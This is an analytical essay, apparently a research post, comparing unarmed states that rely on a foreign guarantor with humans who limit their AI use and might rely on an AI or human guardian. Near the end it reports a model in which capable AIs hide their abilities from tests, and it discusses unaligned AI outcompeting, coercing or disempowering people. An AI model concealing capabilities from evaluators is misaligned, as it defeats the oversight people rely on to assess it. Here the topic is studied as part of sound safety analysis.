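The argument for larger foreign forces is harder to apply to a state that has no army. The American troops in South Korea in 1949 supported a South Korean army three times their size. In Iceland, a foreign garrison would have to do almost all the fighting. Reiter and Poast suggest that a guarantor can sometimes send weapons instead of troops, as the United States does for Taiwan and Israel, but Taiwan and Israel have large armies. Costa Rica, without an army, managed with four fighter planes in 1955 because its attackers were few and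 inept.

Geography can make a guarantee easier to keep. An attacker would need ships or aircraft to reach Iceland, so a guarantor with a strong navy could protect it with fewer troops on the ground. But an island is also hard to retake, which makes it more tempting to seize one before the guarantor can respond. Since 2006 Iceland's defence has depended on forces that would arrive in a crisis, so their speed would matter a great deal.

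That part of the promise has become less certain. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted in May that the United States had cancelled the deployment of a combat team of 4,000 to 5,000 troops to Poland. European allies were also telling the press that the Pentagon would shrink the forces it would rush to Europe if Russia attacked. The second change is more worrying for Iceland, which has no US combat team stationed there.

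Japan is in a much stronger position because it has tens of thousands of American troops and a modern military of its own. Together, these forces change the local balance of power, so Japan does not have to rely on Schelling's argument.

### Too close or too far

A protected state can try to make its guarantor more dependable by drawing closer, for instance by offering bases or supporting its wars. As Glenn Snyder explains in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), moving closer to an ally lowers the risk of abandonment but raises the risk of entrapment, and moving away does the reverse.

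An ally that is sure of its guarantor's support may become more reckless, much as an insured driver may take less care. Figueres's 1954 plan to declare war on Nicaragua followed a firm American statement of support. Snyder observes that a vague commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm and explicit one gives it more leverage over the enemy. A guarantor that wants both has to compromise.

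Snyder built his model for states of roughly equal strength and noted that weaker ones have different motives. In NATO, he wrote, the Europeans depended directly on the United States for their defence, while the United States depended on them only indirectly, through its interest in containing Soviet power. He also thought the dilemma was milder in a world with two superpowers, because the United States would defend Western Europe in its own interest and the allies could therefore quarrel with it without much fear of abandonment. Iceland's conduct in the Cod Wars fits this well.

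For a state that cannot defend itself, abandonment is a much greater risk than entrapment, because it has nothing to fall back on if its guarantor fails to come. It has good reason to accept some entrapment in exchange for protection, as Costa Rica did when it let the contras camp along its border. Since it has no soldiers to send to the guarantor's wars, it risks entrapment mostly through the use of its territory.

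Having no army may make a country a safer ally to protect, because it cannot easily start a war and then call for help. Rubin, writing on the ethics of collective defence, argues that a state may justifiably break its duty to defend an ally if it reasonably expects that the ally is about to entrap it in a war and it cannot otherwise reduce the risk. A guarantor could seldom use this excuse against Iceland. A guarantor could have used the excuse against Costa Rica in the 1950s, when the country had no army but let exiles launch attacks on Nicaragua from its soil.

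This ought to make guarantors more willing to give unarmed states a firm promise, but they also get less in return, since an unarmed ally adds no troops to anyone's defence. *Asymmetric Alliance Treaties* (Turney 2017) argues that strong states sign treaties with weak ones to extend the reach of their foreign policy, while weak states sign for security. On this view, a guarantor that can get bases or political support elsewhere has less reason to take the risk.

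### Lake's theory of hierarchy

David Lake, another political scientist, describes the relationship as more like a form of government than a promise between two independent states. Scholars usually call international politics anarchic because no authority stands above states. In *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007), Lake accepts that nobody has authority over all states but argues that one state can still have authority over some others.

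Lake thinks this authority rests on a bargain in which the dominant state provides order and security, and subordinate states comply with its wishes and accept its right to make some of their decisions. They may hand over a little sovereignty, as in a modern alliance, or nearly all of it, as in a colony. The compacts under which the United States controls the defence of Micronesia and the Marshall Islands fall in between.

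Authority, unlike force, depends on subordinate states accepting it as rightful, so the dominant state has to restrain itself. If it exploits the countries it protects or fails to protect them, they have less reason to comply, and it has to coerce or bribe them into doing what they used to do willingly. Other subordinate states may also judge it by how it treats one of them, which gives a guarantor a reason to keep its promise even to a country of little value.

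Lake tested part of the theory by measuring how subordinate countries were to the United States, using evidence such as American bases, exchange-rate links and dependence on American trade. More subordinate countries spent significantly less of their GDP on defence, which he takes as a sign that they had traded some sovereignty for protection. Williams notes in *Rules and Enforcement* that this result holds for security ties but not for economic ones. Lake suggests that his economic measures may be poor, or that economic dependence on the United States does not bring a promise of protection.

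Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and self-interest, can explain the same figures without assuming that strong states have authority over weak ones. Small allies spend little because they can free ride, as Olson and Zeckhauser showed, and they comply because refusing would harm them. A strong state restrains itself when that is convenient. If its interests change, no court or police force can make it keep the bargain.

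The three countries give realists some support against Lake's explanation, which implies that states spend less on defense because they have accepted a protector. In each case the lack of an army came before the guarantor or had causes other than a bargain over sovereignty. Iceland had no army before it had a guarantor. Japan lost its army because its future guarantor had defeated it. Costa Rica abolished its army partly to deal with rivals at home.

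Lake is more convincing on why a guarantor loses by overreaching. No treaty prevented the United States from frightening Iceland over Greenland, but Iceland responded by seeking other partners, and Rubio had to fly to Reykjavík to repair relations. A realist would reply that Iceland was simply hedging against a less dependable ally. Both explanations fit. If Lake is right, the guarantor loses something whenever it abuses its position. Realists would expect it to lose only as much as the protected state and its other allies can make it lose, and a country without an army can do very little on its own.

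## How often protection has failed

People who argue that a country can do without an army cite Costa Rica, Iceland and Japan because all three survived. They would not cite Costa Rica today if Somoza had managed to install his allies in San José in 1955. Barbey's census also covers only states that still exist, so it leaves out any unarmed state that a neighbour has absorbed. Neither these examples nor the census can show how often such arrangements fail.

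Three countries would be weak evidence even if they had been picked at random. Counting each country's years separately, they have spent about 220 years under an American guarantee, and nobody has conquered any of them. But if the risk of conquest were 1.4 per cent a year, there would still be almost a 5 per cent chance of no conquest in 220 years, so the record can barely rule out a risk that high. Over 75 years, that risk would add up to a 65 per cent chance of conquest. The true risk is surely much lower, but showing this takes larger samples that include cases where protection failed.

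### Promises kept in war

Two studies in the 1980s found that states joined their allies' wars in only about a quarter of cases. This was an unfair test, because many alliance treaties apply only to particular enemies or regions, and many do not require the parties to join in the fighting. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) instead counted a promise as kept if the ally did what the treaty required, and found that allies kept their promises about three-quarters of the time.

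Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended this approach to 2003 in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018) and got a much lower figure. Storm (2023) re-examines their data in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The last two rows of the table are based on that report's case counts, which imply that allies kept about 36 of 59 defence promises before 1945 and 6 of 43 afterwards.

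| Count | Wars covered | Promises covered | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Several kinds, including defence and non-aggression | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | All kinds | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence | 41% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–1944 | Defence | 61% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | Defence | 14% |

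The last figure looks alarming for any state that relies on a guarantor. The American record looks worse, because by this count the United States has kept none of its alliance promises since 1945.

Much of this comes from the counting rules. A war is counted only if it is between recognised states and kills at least 500 people in battle within twelve months. An ally counts as having helped only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or loses 100. A war that triggers several alliances can be counted several times. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, a newer study, estimates that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances triggered by wars over two centuries. It also finds that the rate fell after 1945, but attributes the low rate for alliances with many members to a few closely related cases.

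Storm finds only five cases in which the United States was obliged to defend an ally. Two were crises over islands held by Taiwan. In 1958 the US Navy escorted supply ships towards the besieged islands, and Taiwan kept the islands, but the case is still coded as a broken promise because the Americans did not join the fighting. A third was the 1971 war in which Pakistan lost Bangladesh.

The remaining two cases both come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. The Rio Treaty committed the United States to defending both countries, so it could not have fought for one without fighting the other. The OAS arranged a ceasefire within days and pressed El Salvador to withdraw, which is roughly what the treaty prescribes for a war between members. Costa Rica's rescue in 1955 is not in the data because too few people died. It would also have counted as a failure, since the United States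 sent planes but no troops.

Studying only wars also leaves out the promises that worked. An attacker that expects the guarantor to respond will usually not attack, as the deterrence model implies, so wars happen mostly where the promise looked weak. Suppose guarantors would honour 80 out of 100 guarantees. Attackers are good at judging which ones, so they challenge only 2 of those 80 but 10 of the other 20. A researcher who studied the 12 resulting wars would find that guarantors kept 17 per cent of their promises, although they would have kept 80 per cent of all 100.

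Some evidence supports the assumption behind this example. *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, another study by Leeds, finds that a promise to defend a state makes others less likely to start a military dispute with it. Storm calculates that wars tested 53 per cent of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19 per cent of those active afterwards.

Some untested alliances presumably deterred an attack, while others faced no threat. Nieman and Gibler point out that allies in peaceful regions seldom need to call for help, so their partners seldom have the chance to fail them. The chance that a guarantor would fight for a typical protected state is probably well above 14 per cent, but these data cannot show how far above.

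### States that ceased to exist

Half the countries on an 1816 world map no longer exist, according to *State Death*, a book by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal. The share is smaller among all states that existed between 1816 and 2003, at 50 of 202, according to Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of student notes on an earlier article by Fazal. Most of those 50 were lost through violence. The notes also report only a weak link between a state's power and its survival, which is encouraging for a country without an army.

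Under the definition in those notes, a state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, so many protectorates drop out of the statistics before their protectors absorb them. The Himalayan kingdom of Sikkim, for example, handed its defence and foreign affairs to India in 1950, so India's annexation of it in 1975 would not count as a death.

Fazal finds that the states most likely to die are buffer states, which lie between two rivals, because each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first. Violent deaths of states have become very rare since 1945, and Fazal credits a norm against conquest that the United States has upheld around the world. Two well-known exceptions are South Vietnam, which the North conquered in 1975 after American troops had left, and Kuwait, which Iraq seized in 1990 and an American-led coalition restored within seven months.

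This is another reason not to generalise from the three countries. Iceland and Japan are islands, and Costa Rica does not lie between two rival powers, so all three would probably have been safer than average even without a guarantor. Luxembourg and Korea, which both lost their independence, were buffer states. Fazal suggested in an interview with E-International Relations that Ukraine could be seen as one too.

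### Luxembourg, 1914 and 1940

In 1867 France and Prussia nearly went to war over Luxembourg. The great powers settled the crisis in the Treaty of London, which made the country permanently neutral. Prussia withdrew its garrison, and Luxembourg had to demolish its fortress and keep only enough soldiers for public order. In return, the powers collectively guaranteed its neutrality.

Within weeks, the British foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, told Parliament that a collective guarantee obliged the signatories to act together but none of them to act alone. Prussia was a signatory, so if it attacked, the guarantors could not all act together. On Stanley's reading, the guarantee would therefore fail against one of the two most likely attackers.

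German troops occupied Luxembourg on 2 August 1914. Its government protested, but its few hundred soldiers did not fight. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the French ambassador that Britain had no duty to respond, citing the position it had taken in 1867. Two days later Britain went to war over Belgium, whose guarantee it interpreted more strictly. Unlike Luxembourg, Belgium also had ports facing the English coast, so the difference in wording may have been partly an excuse. Germany still occupied both countries for most of the next four years.

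Luxembourg returned to neutrality after the First World War. In August 1939 Germany promised to respect that neutrality, but it invaded on 10 May 1940. French cavalry crossed the border to help, but the Germans held most of the country by that evening. In 1942 Germany annexed Luxembourg in practice and began conscripting its young men.

American troops liberated the capital in September 1944. Luxembourg then introduced conscription, gave up neutrality and became a founding member of NATO. Conscription could not have stopped Germany, which had overrun the much larger Dutch army in five days. But Luxembourg evidently no longer wanted to rely on other countries' promises while having almost no soldiers of its own.

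### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Ukraine wanted a binding guarantee in return for giving them up, but the United States would not offer one. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to ask the UN Security Council to help Ukraine if it faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments.

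The American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text. The Ukrainian and Russian versions use a word that normally means "guarantees", which helps explain why many Ukrainians later believed the West had promised to defend them. Ukraine's negotiators knew it had not, because they had asked for a stronger commitment and did not get one.

Russia broke its promise in 2014 when it seized Crimea. Ukraine asked for consultations, but the Russian foreign minister would not take part. After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, the United States and Britain sent large quantities of weapons but no troops to fight. This was arguably more than the memorandum required, since it did not oblige them to defend Ukraine.

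Moscow controlled the codes needed to launch the warheads that some people think Ukraine should have kept. Ukraine would have needed years to gain full control of them, probably under sanctions, so it gave up less power than one might assume from the number of warheads. The army it kept was more useful in 2022, because it held Kyiv long enough for Western weapons to arrive.

### Korea, 1904 to 1910

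Japan went to war with Russia in February 1904, partly over which of them would dominate Korea. That month, with Japanese troops already in Seoul, Korea signed a protocol in which Japan "definitively" guaranteed Korea's independence and territorial integrity. The protocol also allowed Japan to occupy strategic places and to take whatever measures it thought necessary if a third power or domestic unrest threatened Korea.

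In August 1904, Korea had to accept financial and diplomatic advisers chosen by Japan. In November 1905, while Japanese soldiers surrounded the palace, Korean ministers signed a treaty that made the country a protectorate and gave Japan control of its foreign affairs. The treaty marks Korea's death as a state under the definition in the notes on Fazal's article.

The Korean emperor, Gojong, never accepted the treaty and looked for help elsewhere. An 1882 agreement committed the United States to use its good offices if another power treated Korea unjustly. President Theodore Roosevelt did not act on it, and the United States quickly closed its legation in Seoul. In 1907 Gojong secretly sent envoys to the peace conference at The Hague, which refused to admit them. Japan forced him to abdicate and disbanded what remained of the Korean army. It annexed Korea in August 1910, six years after guaranteeing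 its independence.

A larger Korean army might have made Japan's takeover harder, but Japan had just defeated Russia. Korea's worse problem was that no other power wanted to protect it from Japan, its guarantor. Britain was allied with Japan, the United States accepted Japan's control of Korea, and Russia had lost.

### Greenland, 2025 and 2026

Denmark, a founding member of NATO, depends heavily on the United States to defend Greenland, a self-governing territory in the Danish kingdom. American forces have used bases there under a 1951 agreement. After President Trump returned to office in 2025, he demanded control of the island, citing American security. Percival (2026) reports in *Trump secures Greenland military deal* that Trump refused to rule out military or economic measures to acquire it. In January 2026 he threatened Denmark and other European countries with tariffs over the dispute,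 but dropped the threat within days.

The United States, Denmark and Greenland signed a compromise in New York on 22 September 2026. The *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* and its partners reaffirms Danish sovereignty and recognises the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. The United States may expand Pituffik Space Base and open two more "defense areas", at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. It may also propose more areas, and if the parties cannot agree within 90 days, the talks move up to deputy ministers and then to ministers. The parties decide "implementation details" by mutual agreement, which leaves open to dispute whether Denmark could refuse a new base altogether.

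Percival adds that the United States gains a say over sensitive foreign investments. No state outside NATO may build military installations in Greenland or keep forces there, according to ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026). The agreement has no end date, and an independent Greenland would have to stay in NATO and take over Denmark's obligations. Iceland, by comparison, can end its agreement with the United States in about eighteen months.

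The parties described the result very differently. Trump announced "permanent control over security, and all other needs, in Greenland" (CBS News, *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S*, 2026). Denmark and Greenland insisted that the agreement would leave sovereignty intact (Reuters, *Greenland, Denmark say Trump deal won't compromise sovereignty*, 2026). The Danish foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, said that the Americans had moved from their initial position (Xinhua, *Danish, Greenlandic leaders welcome U.S. security deal as trust concerns linger*, 2026). The Irish Times' *Greenland deal a reward for US bullying* (2026) argues that the document compromises Danish sovereignty.

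The text supports Denmark's position that it still owns Greenland. It also supports the critics on who controls the island's defence, because Denmark cannot end the American presence without American consent. Denmark had already conceded some of this control in the 1951 agreement, which ran for as long as the North Atlantic Treaty and let the United States open bases with Danish consent.

The Greenlandic parliament approved the agreement without opposition in early November, and the Danish parliament followed on 19 November by 109 votes to none. The agreement takes effect once the United States receives formal notice, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026). Løkke Rasmussen said it "removes all uncertainty" but that trust in the United States needed rebuilding (Bryant, *Danish MPs approve Greenland security pact with US*, 2026).

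No territory changed hands, so this was a much milder failure than Korea's. It exposed a gap like the one in Luxembourg's guarantee, because NATO's members have no realistic way to defend one another against the strongest of them. Denmark has an army and dozens of allies, but together they could hardly have held Greenland against the United States. Trump more likely settled because taking the island would have wrecked the alliance and he could get most of what he wanted without doing so.

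### Restraint reversed in Haiti and kept in Panama

Haiti's army overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in 1991. An American-led force restored him three years later, and in 1995 he disbanded the army, though he never managed to remove it from the constitution. Thousands of soldiers lost their jobs, and some joined the rebels who helped drive Aristide from office again in 2004.

UN peacekeepers provided much of Haiti's internal security for the next thirteen years. President Jovenel Moïse brought back the army in 2017 as they left. The new force had only a few hundred soldiers at first, and it did not stop gangs from taking over most of the capital. Haiti faced no serious foreign attacker during these years. Its attempt to go without an army failed because the state could not keep order at home, a problem that a guarantee against invasion does not address.

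Panama also got rid of an army that had ruled the country. The United States destroyed Panama's military in the invasion of December 1989, and the new government abolished what was left in 1990. In 1992, voters rejected a package of constitutional reforms that included a ban on having an army, but the legislature adopted the ban two years later.

Panama has remained without an army because of advantages that Haiti lacked. Many of its former soldiers joined the new police, so fewer of them had a grievance. Canal revenue helps pay for the police, which now include a well-armed border force. The United States has a treaty right to defend the canal's neutrality and an obvious interest in using it. That interest can also threaten Panama. In 2025, Trump said the United States would take the canal back.

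### The norm against conquest or the guarantor?

Very few states have been eliminated by force since 1945, even among those without a guarantor. The norm against conquest, which bans taking another state's territory by force, therefore probably accounts for some of the safety of Costa Rica, Iceland and Japan. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, trace the ban to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 and the UN Charter.

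The pact did little good while nobody enforced it. Japan seized Manchuria three years later, and Germany then overran much of Europe. If Fazal is right that the norm has depended on the United States since 1945, it is not a second, independent safeguard for a country under American protection, because the norm and the protection could both fail at once if Washington lost interest.

The norm against conquest may also explain less of the decline in state deaths than it seems to. In *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), the political scientist Douglas Lemke tests the claim that the norm made state death rarer. His data also cover groups that hold territory without international recognition, such as the government of Somaliland. A review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that the norm appears to have lowered death rates more for these groups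 than for sovereign states. One would expect the opposite if the norm works by protecting recognised states. Nuclear weapons and the falling economic value of land may account for part of the decline.

Botswana had neither an army nor a formal guarantor when it became independent in 1966, and two of its neighbours, Rhodesia and South Africa, were hostile and much better armed. Neither tried to annex it, but Rhodesian forces raided across the border, and Botswana created an army in 1977. The norm against annexation seems to have preserved the state without protecting its people from attack.

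The norm hardly covers the danger Costa Rica faced, because the invaders of 1948 and 1955 wanted to replace its government, not annex the country. The guarantor therefore deserves more of the credit. Somoza disguised the 1955 attack as a revolt to keep the OAS out, which suggests that he took the treaty seriously. Iceland and Japan are harder to judge. The Soviet Union never attacked either after they gained their guarantees, but the reason may have been American forces, the norm or a lack of interest.

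Records of what potential attackers discussed, such as those that show Stalin asking how many American troops were in South Korea, would help show whether protection deters attacks. Researchers could also compare similar weak neighbouring states, some with a guarantor and some without. That comparison is difficult for states without armies because almost all of them have some kind of protection.

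The next few years may provide a better test of whether guarantees protect weak states. Fazal argues in *Conquests Are Back* (2025) that the norm against conquest is crumbling, and the RealClearWorld version of the essay, *Conquest Is Back* (2025), warns that other powers may be tempted to take land if Russia keeps Ukrainian territory and wins recognition for it. Hathaway and Shapiro see the same danger in Trump's threats to take territory. If the norm fails while American guarantees hold, weak states without a guarantor should lose land first. If protected states lose land just as often, their guarantees probably added little.

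## Could humans who limit their use of AI rely on a guardian?

Humans who limit their use of AI would need a guardian only if doing so left them unable to look after themselves. The strategy-stealing assumption, that people can match a dangerous AI by doing much the same things, offers some hope that they could manage alone, but it is least likely to hold for people who limit their use of AI.

### Copying a rival's strategy

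Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, wanted to use the idea in other arguments, for instance to show that a proposed way of aligning AI would have acceptable results. Christiano starts from a world in which unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals people don't share, controls 1 per cent of resources and humans control the other 99. Jessica Taylor had argued that humans could expect to keep their 99 per cent because they could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, all hundred players are in the same position, and each should expect a hundredth of the final total.

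The humans need "flexible" influence, such as money or general-purpose computers, so that they can decide later what to use it for. An AI that wants paperclips and a group that wants happy people can therefore behave alike for a long time and differ only in what they eventually make.

Christiano lists several ways the assumption could fail. One of the two most relevant here is that people have "other preferences" and care about how they gain power as well as how much they get. They may refuse to lie, to threaten civilians, or to let a machine decide whether to start a war. A rival without these scruples can use strategies that restrained humans will not copy.

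Humans are also fragile. An unaligned AI could threaten to kill people, who might have no equivalent threat to make in return. A guardian would have to prevent such an attack, because it could not bring back anyone who had died. Luxembourg and Kuwait, by contrast, were able to recover their independence after being occupied.

Christiano replies that a scrupulous majority can stop an unscrupulous minority without copying it. A town whose police outnumber its extortionists can deal with them without taking up extortion itself. This seems right, but only while the scrupulous are in the majority. Suppose they hold 80 per cent of the world's resources, and their resources grow by 4 per cent a year while their rivals' grow by 6 per cent. They lose their majority after about 73 years, or in less than ten if their rivals' resources grow by 20 per cent a year.

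In the discussion below the essay, Christiano added that people might not try to keep their share. He was particularly worried that they would hand resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time. He was less worried about people dropping out of the competition, though that also leaves unaligned AI with a larger share.

Wei Dai, another researcher, raised a different objection there, that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, and that people cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that he meant an AI that follows what its user would want on reflection, which includes gaining influence and staying in control of it. Such an AI helps people who are willing to let it choose their strategy, but it does much less for people who have decided to make such choices themselves.

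### Values that lose even with aligned AI

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that good values may be at a disadvantage even if engineers solve alignment completely. He assumes that human workers cannot compete with AI in the long run. Human values might still compete if very capable AIs worked toward goals that people chose, but he is not sure they would succeed.

Carlsmith separates this worry from arms races, in which all sides lose and would prefer an agreement, whereas here some rivals would have no reason to agree. He imagines "locust-like" agents that want to grow and consume as fast as possible for its own sake. They would use up everything they captured to reach the next thing sooner, while people who wanted to live on their resources would expand more slowly. Moral rules, frail bodies and a habit of thinking before acting could handicap people in the same way.

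The classic remedy is to limit competition by preventing such rivals from arising or by capping their growth and weapons. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this, but he also finds it frightening, because anyone able to enforce such limits could become a tyrant or freeze the world in a bad state.

Carlsmith concedes that he chose the rival in his example, a locust. A real competitor might be nothing like one, and many bad agents would have scruples or weaknesses of their own. The problem would also be smaller if defending resources were much easier than seizing them, since agents that grow slowly could then keep what they had. Still, a guardian is one way to limit competition, and he worries that a guardian able to hold back everyone who threatens humans who limit their use of AI could probably also rule those humans.

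### The analogy as an argument

The case for relying on a guardian can be put in four premises:

1. Some states gave up arms and kept their way of life.
2. A guarantor's protection was a main reason.
3. A guardian could stand to restrained humans as the guarantor stood to those states.
4. The conditions that kept the guarantor reliable would still hold.

If all four are true, humans who limit their use of AI have some reason to expect that a guardian would protect them. No author seems to have made this comparison with Costa Rica, Iceland or Japan by name, so the analogy is tentative. The closest precedent may be a reader's comment on a proposal for a peacekeeping AI, which likened the AI to the United States acting as world policeman while promising to respect other countries' sovereignty.

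Of the three countries, only Costa Rica fits premise 1 as worded. Iceland had no army to give up, and Japan built a new one. Costa Rica and Iceland both fit the looser claim that a country can do without an army and keep its way of life, and the evidence for that claim is good.

An army is much easier to give up than AI. Costa Rica's army and police together cost about 1 per cent of GDP and made nothing the country could sell. AI does ordinary work as well as military work, so people who refuse it may lose income every year. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies that keep strict human oversight will lose out to companies that hand control to AI, and that states will face similar pressure. The size of the loss would depend on which uses of AI people refuse. They might lose very little by keeping AI out of court judgments, but keeping it out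 of factories and laboratories could leave them far behind within a few years.

Japan's experience suggests that a limit may also remain in force formally but lose much of its effect. Japan still bans "war potential", yet it has one of the world's larger militaries. People who promise to keep a human in charge could redefine "in charge" in the same gradual way, until the human only signs what the AI has decided.

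Premise 2 is true of Costa Rica in 1955, probably true of Japan and harder to judge for Iceland. Geography and the norm against conquest also helped protect these countries. Humans who limit their use of AI would live in the same economy as the AI systems they were worried about, and no comparable norm protects people who fall behind. They would therefore depend on their guardian more than any of the three countries depended on the United States.

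### Three possible guardians

People who command AI, such as a company or a group of fellow citizens, could act as guardians. They would need food and air too, and might have relatives among the people they protected. But they would have no treaty or tradition of protection to uphold, and there might be very few of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could greatly concentrate power within and between countries.

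A state with superior AI would be much closer to a traditional guarantor. In 2026 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a plan for what it calls middle powers, including Britain, Japan and South Korea. Forethought expects American companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and imagines the United States producing 99 per cent of the world's output. The middle powers would try to stay safe by making themselves useful to the US government before that happened. Unlike humans who limit their use of AI, these countries want as much advanced AI as they can get, but someone else controls it.

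*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a new kind of guardian, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) built to protect. The leading powers would agree on its duties in advance and check that its builders had kept to them. It would stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, but leave ordinary crime to governments. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would first tell Russia that the invasion would fail, then, if necessary, destroy Russia's weapons without hurting anyone. The major powers could change its duties or retire it only by consensus.

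The proposal assumes that people know how to build an AI they can trust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), however, predicts that the states ordering the most powerful systems will want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, which would make an impartial guardian less likely than a national one.

Humans who limit their use of AI could be ruined without being attacked, a danger that the American treaties do not cover and that all three guardians have to deal with. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford even necessities. A commenter on the night watchman proposal named this as one of the catastrophes that could still occur while the watchman kept the peace, though enforced peace might make it easier to avoid because states would feel less pressure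 to compete.

Restrained humans would therefore need more than a guarantor usually offers, perhaps reserved land or a guaranteed income. The history of states without armies offers little guidance on such provisions. Kulveit and colleagues mention the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose cultures are in some ways livelier than ever but who have little influence over the states around them. They may be a closer precedent than Iceland, and a discouraging one, because stronger governments promised many of these peoples land by treaty and later took much of it. Premise 3 is reasonable as a claim about protection against violence but weak as a claim about other needs.

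### Something the guardian wants

Premise 4 concerns whether a guardian would have the same reasons to behave well that the United States had. The most important was that the United States needed something from Iceland, and it left Keflavík when it no longer did.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns this into a model. Humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI could still produce a fraction θ of its output if humans stopped helping, so their help adds 1 − θ. An AI that does not care about people will pay at most that for their help. Humans need some share of the resources, x, to be as well off as they were before AI. Trade can therefore keep them that well off only if 1 − θ is greater than x. (It must also exceed the minimum that keeps human labour and institutions running.)

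For example, if AI makes resources ten times as productive when humans use them, x is one tenth under the formula Mohseni uses for calculations. Trade could then work as long as the AI was no more than 90 per cent independent. At 95 per cent, the AI would give up at most 5 per cent of the resources, half of what people need.

This condition does not depend on the AI's overall capability. An extremely capable AI that still needs people to run its power stations may treat them better than a weaker one that doesn't need them. The model also applies to human guardians. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the people who control it take its place in the bargain.

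Mutual need does not ensure a good deal for the weaker side, either. The weaker side can count on only what it would have if the talks failed, which may be worse than what it had before the two sides met. Japan accepted American bases in 1951 without a security guarantee in return because its alternatives were poor.

Leverage also depends on being hard to replace. Iceland had a location no other country could offer. Mohseni finds that if several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. In Forethought's plan, the middle powers have chips and the equipment to make them. People who limit their use of AI are less likely to control anything AI developers cannot get elsewhere.

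The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he imagines an AI that wants zinc, cares nothing for people, and is strong enough to rob them. Even if people cannot escape or punish the AI, a patient one will take only some of what they produce and leave them enough to keep producing. If the AI has no long-term stake in them, they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it pays in advance, since it cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if humans can neither punish nor escape the AI and the AI is also short-sighted.

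This explains well why strong rulers often leave their subjects something, but it applies only while human output is worth having. An AI whose own machines mined zinc more cheaply would lose nothing if the miners went on strike. Mohseni gives the example of American horses and mules. Their owners had good reason to look after them until tractors and motor vehicles arrived, and then most of the population disappeared.

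People can also be safe because they have nothing anyone wants, which may be part of the reason nobody has invaded Niue. Mohseni accepts that an AI able to meet all its goals without touching human property would leave people no worse off. But humans who limit their use of AI would still need land, food and energy, and an AI with open-ended goals could use the land and energy too.

### Rivals who want the same allies

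Iceland's position was stronger because the Soviet Union was willing to buy its fish. Forethought similarly recommends that the middle powers help the United States beat China but be ready to turn to China if Washington withholds its best AI. Thompson makes the same point about AIs, arguing that if people can move from one AI's territory to another's, an AI that takes too much will drive them away and lose future income.

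Mohseni calculates that competition between AIs raises the human share, but only up to the value of human help. Once that help is worth nothing, ten rival AIs will offer no more for it than one would. Rival states could find humans who limit their use of AI useful for longer than rival AIs would, because states also want votes, territory and diplomatic support.

The night watchman would remove this condition on purpose. One of its duties is to prevent anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that is not aligned with it, so the people it protected would have nobody else to turn to. A variant with one American and one Chinese night watchman would keep some rivalry but leave open who settles their disputes.

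A protected state need not face disaster as soon as its guardian's rival disappears. The United States kept its promise to defend Iceland after the Cold War, but it still had other allies watching how it behaved.

### The option of rearming

Costa Rica's Assembly could raise an army by a simple majority, and Japan built one. A state that can rearm does not have to accept whatever its guarantor offers. For humans who limit their use of AI, the equivalent of rearming would be using the AI they had refused.

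At first this might be easy, since they could buy the same systems as everyone else. It would become harder if the leaders got far ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that countries or companies at the frontier could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that this is likely, because progress may be gradual enough that no single step gives a decisive advantage, and a competitor might catch up by stealing the numerical weights that make up a trained model. But stealing and running a frontier model takes great skill, and people who had avoided AI for years would struggle to do it.

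They might also fail to notice when their time was running out. Japan could watch China's navy grow and decide to buy missiles, but an AI's abilities are harder to observe. Mohseni shows that if people would halt a highly capable AI once they recognised it, every such AI, even a well-meaning one, may have reason to hide its ability. Tests would then reveal least about the AIs that people most needed to assess.

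People who limited their use of AI so that they could make certain decisions themselves would also lose that ability if they gave up the limits, whereas Japan could have missiles and still keep its elections and way of life. Their threat to give up the limits would therefore be less believable than Japan's threat to rearm, and a guardian could take them less seriously.

### Citizens who can object

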